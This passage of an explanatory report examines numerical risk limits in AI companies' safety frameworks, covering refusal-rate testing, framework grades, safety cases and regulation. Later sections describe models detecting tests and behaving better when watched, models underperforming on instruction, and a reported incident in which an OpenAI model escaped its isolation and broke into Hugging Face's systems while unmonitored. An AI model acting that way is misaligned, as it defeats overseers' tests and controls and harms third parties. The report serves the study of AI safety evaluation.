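| 2.5 per cent | 97 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 45 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 6 per cent | 23 per cent | Under 1 per cent |

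The lenient rule would pass nearly a quarter of models that are clearly over the limit, while the strict rule would reject more than half of those twice as safe as required. A developer can mostly avoid these wrongful rejections by running more tests. With 1,000 queries, a model with a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent would pass the strict rule more than 99 per cent of the time. A chatbot can answer that many queries in minutes, so an AI developer can gather the evidence for the strict rule far faster than a carmaker, which has to wait for fatal crashes.

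A rate per query also understates the chance that a user who keeps trying will get an answer. If a model answers 5 per cent of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer is 40 per cent after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 per cent after fifty.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, the model might always answer 1 in 20 of the questions and never answer the rest. Repeating a refused question would then never work, but a user who tried ten different questions would still have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Developers could measure the risk from repeated attempts directly by giving testers a goal and ten attempts each, then counting how many testers succeed. That figure would reflect the danger better than the share of single queries answered.

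### Grades for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for every criterion.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall.

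| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Treating risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |

The last row includes thresholds, and a company that copied the best work of every company would still score only 39 per cent there. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them by a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

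These grades measure what companies wrote down, not how safely they behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The criteria are also based on a scheme from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a company that disagrees with the scheme will not find its score persuasive. The finding about risk tolerance is easier to check, since anyone can look for the condition in a framework.

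Under the study's proposed remedy, a company would state its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then choose a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once that sign appears. Risk modelling would have to show why that protection keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance, with a margin for surprises. If the company couldn't reach the required level of protection, it would pause development or release.

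An invented example shows how this would produce a limit on answers. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out an attack killing more than 50 people. It estimates that 20 people a year will seriously attempt such an attack, that each will put ten restricted queries to the model, and that a person who gets an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding because of it.

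If the model answers 5 per cent of queries, each person has a 40 per cent chance of getting an answer. The yearly risk is then 20 × 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.008, or about 1 in 125. This is 80 times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the model could answer only about 1 query in 2,000. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 test queries, with none answered.

Every input here is a guess, and a biologist might change the last one by a factor of 100 in either direction, but would know which number to dispute. Critics of xAI's limit of 1 in 20 had no such inputs to examine, because the limit was a pass mark for a safeguard and xAI stated no tolerance to justify it.

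### Safety cases with several thresholds

A developer will usually have to meet more than one threshold. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable patterns for safety cases, including one for accepting a risk based on thresholds. Like AISI, they divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them.

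For a chatbot, the main claim might be that the model does not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack. The developer could divide this claim into three smaller ones, each with its own threshold: the model answers few restricted queries, a separate filter catches most of the answers that get through, and staff suspend persistent offenders within a day. Test results would support each smaller claim. The hardest part to write is the argument that meeting all three thresholds makes the main claim true.

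The failure rates of a model and its filter can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. Suppose the model answers 5 per cent of restricted queries and the filter, tested separately, misses 10 per cent of restricted answers. If the failures are independent, 0.5 per cent of the queries produce an answer that reaches the user. But a question disguised as fiction might fool both the model and the filter. If the filter misses half of the answers the model gives, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent, five times as high. The developer therefore has to test the two together, just as a mine's timer and battery need a joint test.

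Requiring a model to meet every threshold protects the public well, but it can also cause safe models to fail. With five thresholds, each tested at 95 per cent confidence, a model that exceeds any one of them has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all five tests. But if a safe model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. A developer will then want to offset a narrow failure on one test with a good result on another. That may be reasonable if the risk model supports it, but the developer should write the rule for doing so before seeing the results.

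Lee and colleagues also explain why safety cases go out of date. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The supplier of a government office's AI system may change the underlying model without notice, so a failure rate measured in March might not describe the system in April. Lee and colleagues propose connecting the safety case to live measurements and updating it continually, which is sensible if somebody is obliged to act when a measurement crosses its threshold.

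They also note that many AI systems lack a trustworthy standard of correctness, so developers argue that a system is no worse than what people already use. Stelling and colleagues found a similar comparison in several frameworks, which measure risk against competitors' models. Such comparisons can let risk accumulate across releases. If five releases in a row are each 10 per cent riskier than the one before, every developer can call its increase small, but the last model is 61 per cent riskier than the original baseline.

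### Why a test rate may not carry over to use

An answer rate depends on the mix of questions. Blunt requests, such as one for nerve gas instructions, are easy to refuse and lower the rate, while cleverly disguised requests raise it. A developer can reduce a model's rate from 8 per cent to 4 per cent without changing the model, by adding enough blunt requests, all refused, to double the question set. xAI kept its question set internal. This was prudent, because published questions would help attackers and might end up in training data, but it also meant that outsiders could not judge the mix.

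Grading the answers introduces another error. Developers commonly use a second AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. If this grader misses one harmful answer in five and never marks a harmless answer as harmful, a true rate of 6 per cent is measured as 4.8 per cent and passes a 5 per cent limit. Running more queries makes the measured rate more precise but does not correct this error. A developer can estimate the grader's error by having experts grade a random sample by hand, and should correct the measured rate before comparing it with the limit.

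The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests. Tests of AI models have a further problem because a model may detect that it is being tested. xAI warned in both of its 2025 frameworks that a system might then change its behaviour, "intentionally or unintentionally". Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of restricted test queries as tests and refuses all of those, but answers 10 per cent of other restricted queries. It would answer 2 per cent of restricted queries in the test and 10 per cent of those from real users.

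This problem probably gets worse as models improve, so a low failure rate is weakest as evidence when the model is most capable. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a first-tier model can tell that it is being tested if prompted to consider it, and may underperform slightly when instructed to. A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. According to 日本時事新聞, some of OpenAI's tests replay its staff's recorded programming sessions to see how a new model would behave. Staff also use a model in their ordinary work, under constant monitoring, before its public release. These methods are considerably better than a list of forbidden questions. But OpenAI's staff are not trying to build weapons, so the tests reveal more about a model's own misbehaviour than about how it responds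 to malicious users.

A developer can also fail to measure at all. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on this model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even a perfect alert rate would not have helped with the monitor off. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

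### What outside rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Its safety chapter asks developers to set measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain why their method keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The company chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, just as it chooses the figures under Articles 9 and 15 of the Act, which cover high-risk systems.

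The code may have made frameworks more alike without making them more precise. xAI's June 2026 framework and OpenAI's document share a sentence about taking account of "the scale and probability of harm", but neither company attaches a value to the scale or the probability.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could discourage developers from setting numerical limits, because a prosecutor can prove far more easily that a model answered 7 per cent of restricted queries than that a company's overall judgement was unreasonable. There is no evidence that this was xAI's motive, and its December 2025 framework contained both limits and declared that it complied with the California law.

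### A number or a judgement

The main argument for explicit limits, made by Stelling and colleagues, is that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it names one, and outsiders can't examine a level that exists only in the choice of safeguards. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. For example, anyone who compares the December and June versions of xAI's framework can see that two commitments disappeared. Outsiders could not have noticed a change if xAI had promised only "acceptable" risk from the start.

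OpenAI argues that judgement is needed because a test score is only a rough substitute for the danger. Its staff have to consider how sound each test was and what expert testers found. With a fixed pass mark, a company would have to ignore a worrying result from an expert because the average was fine, or hold back a model because of a badly written test. This argument is strongest for abilities that no earlier model had, since nobody has the data to set a sensible limit for them. It is much weaker for refusals, which developers already count and, in xAI's case, publish.

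The AI Lab Watch post takes a third position, objecting to the quality of the numbers. It calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless" and says that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. A limit of one lie in two is hard to defend on any grounds, and a bad number can do harm if it reassures people. But the post could make this criticism in a few lines because xAI had published the figure.

Numerical limits and judgement are also compatible if judgement can only make the decision stricter. A developer could promise never to release a model whose upper bound exceeds a published limit, and remain free to hold back a model that passes. OpenAI already errs on the strict side by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear. None of these companies has published a limit that its own executives cannot later remove.
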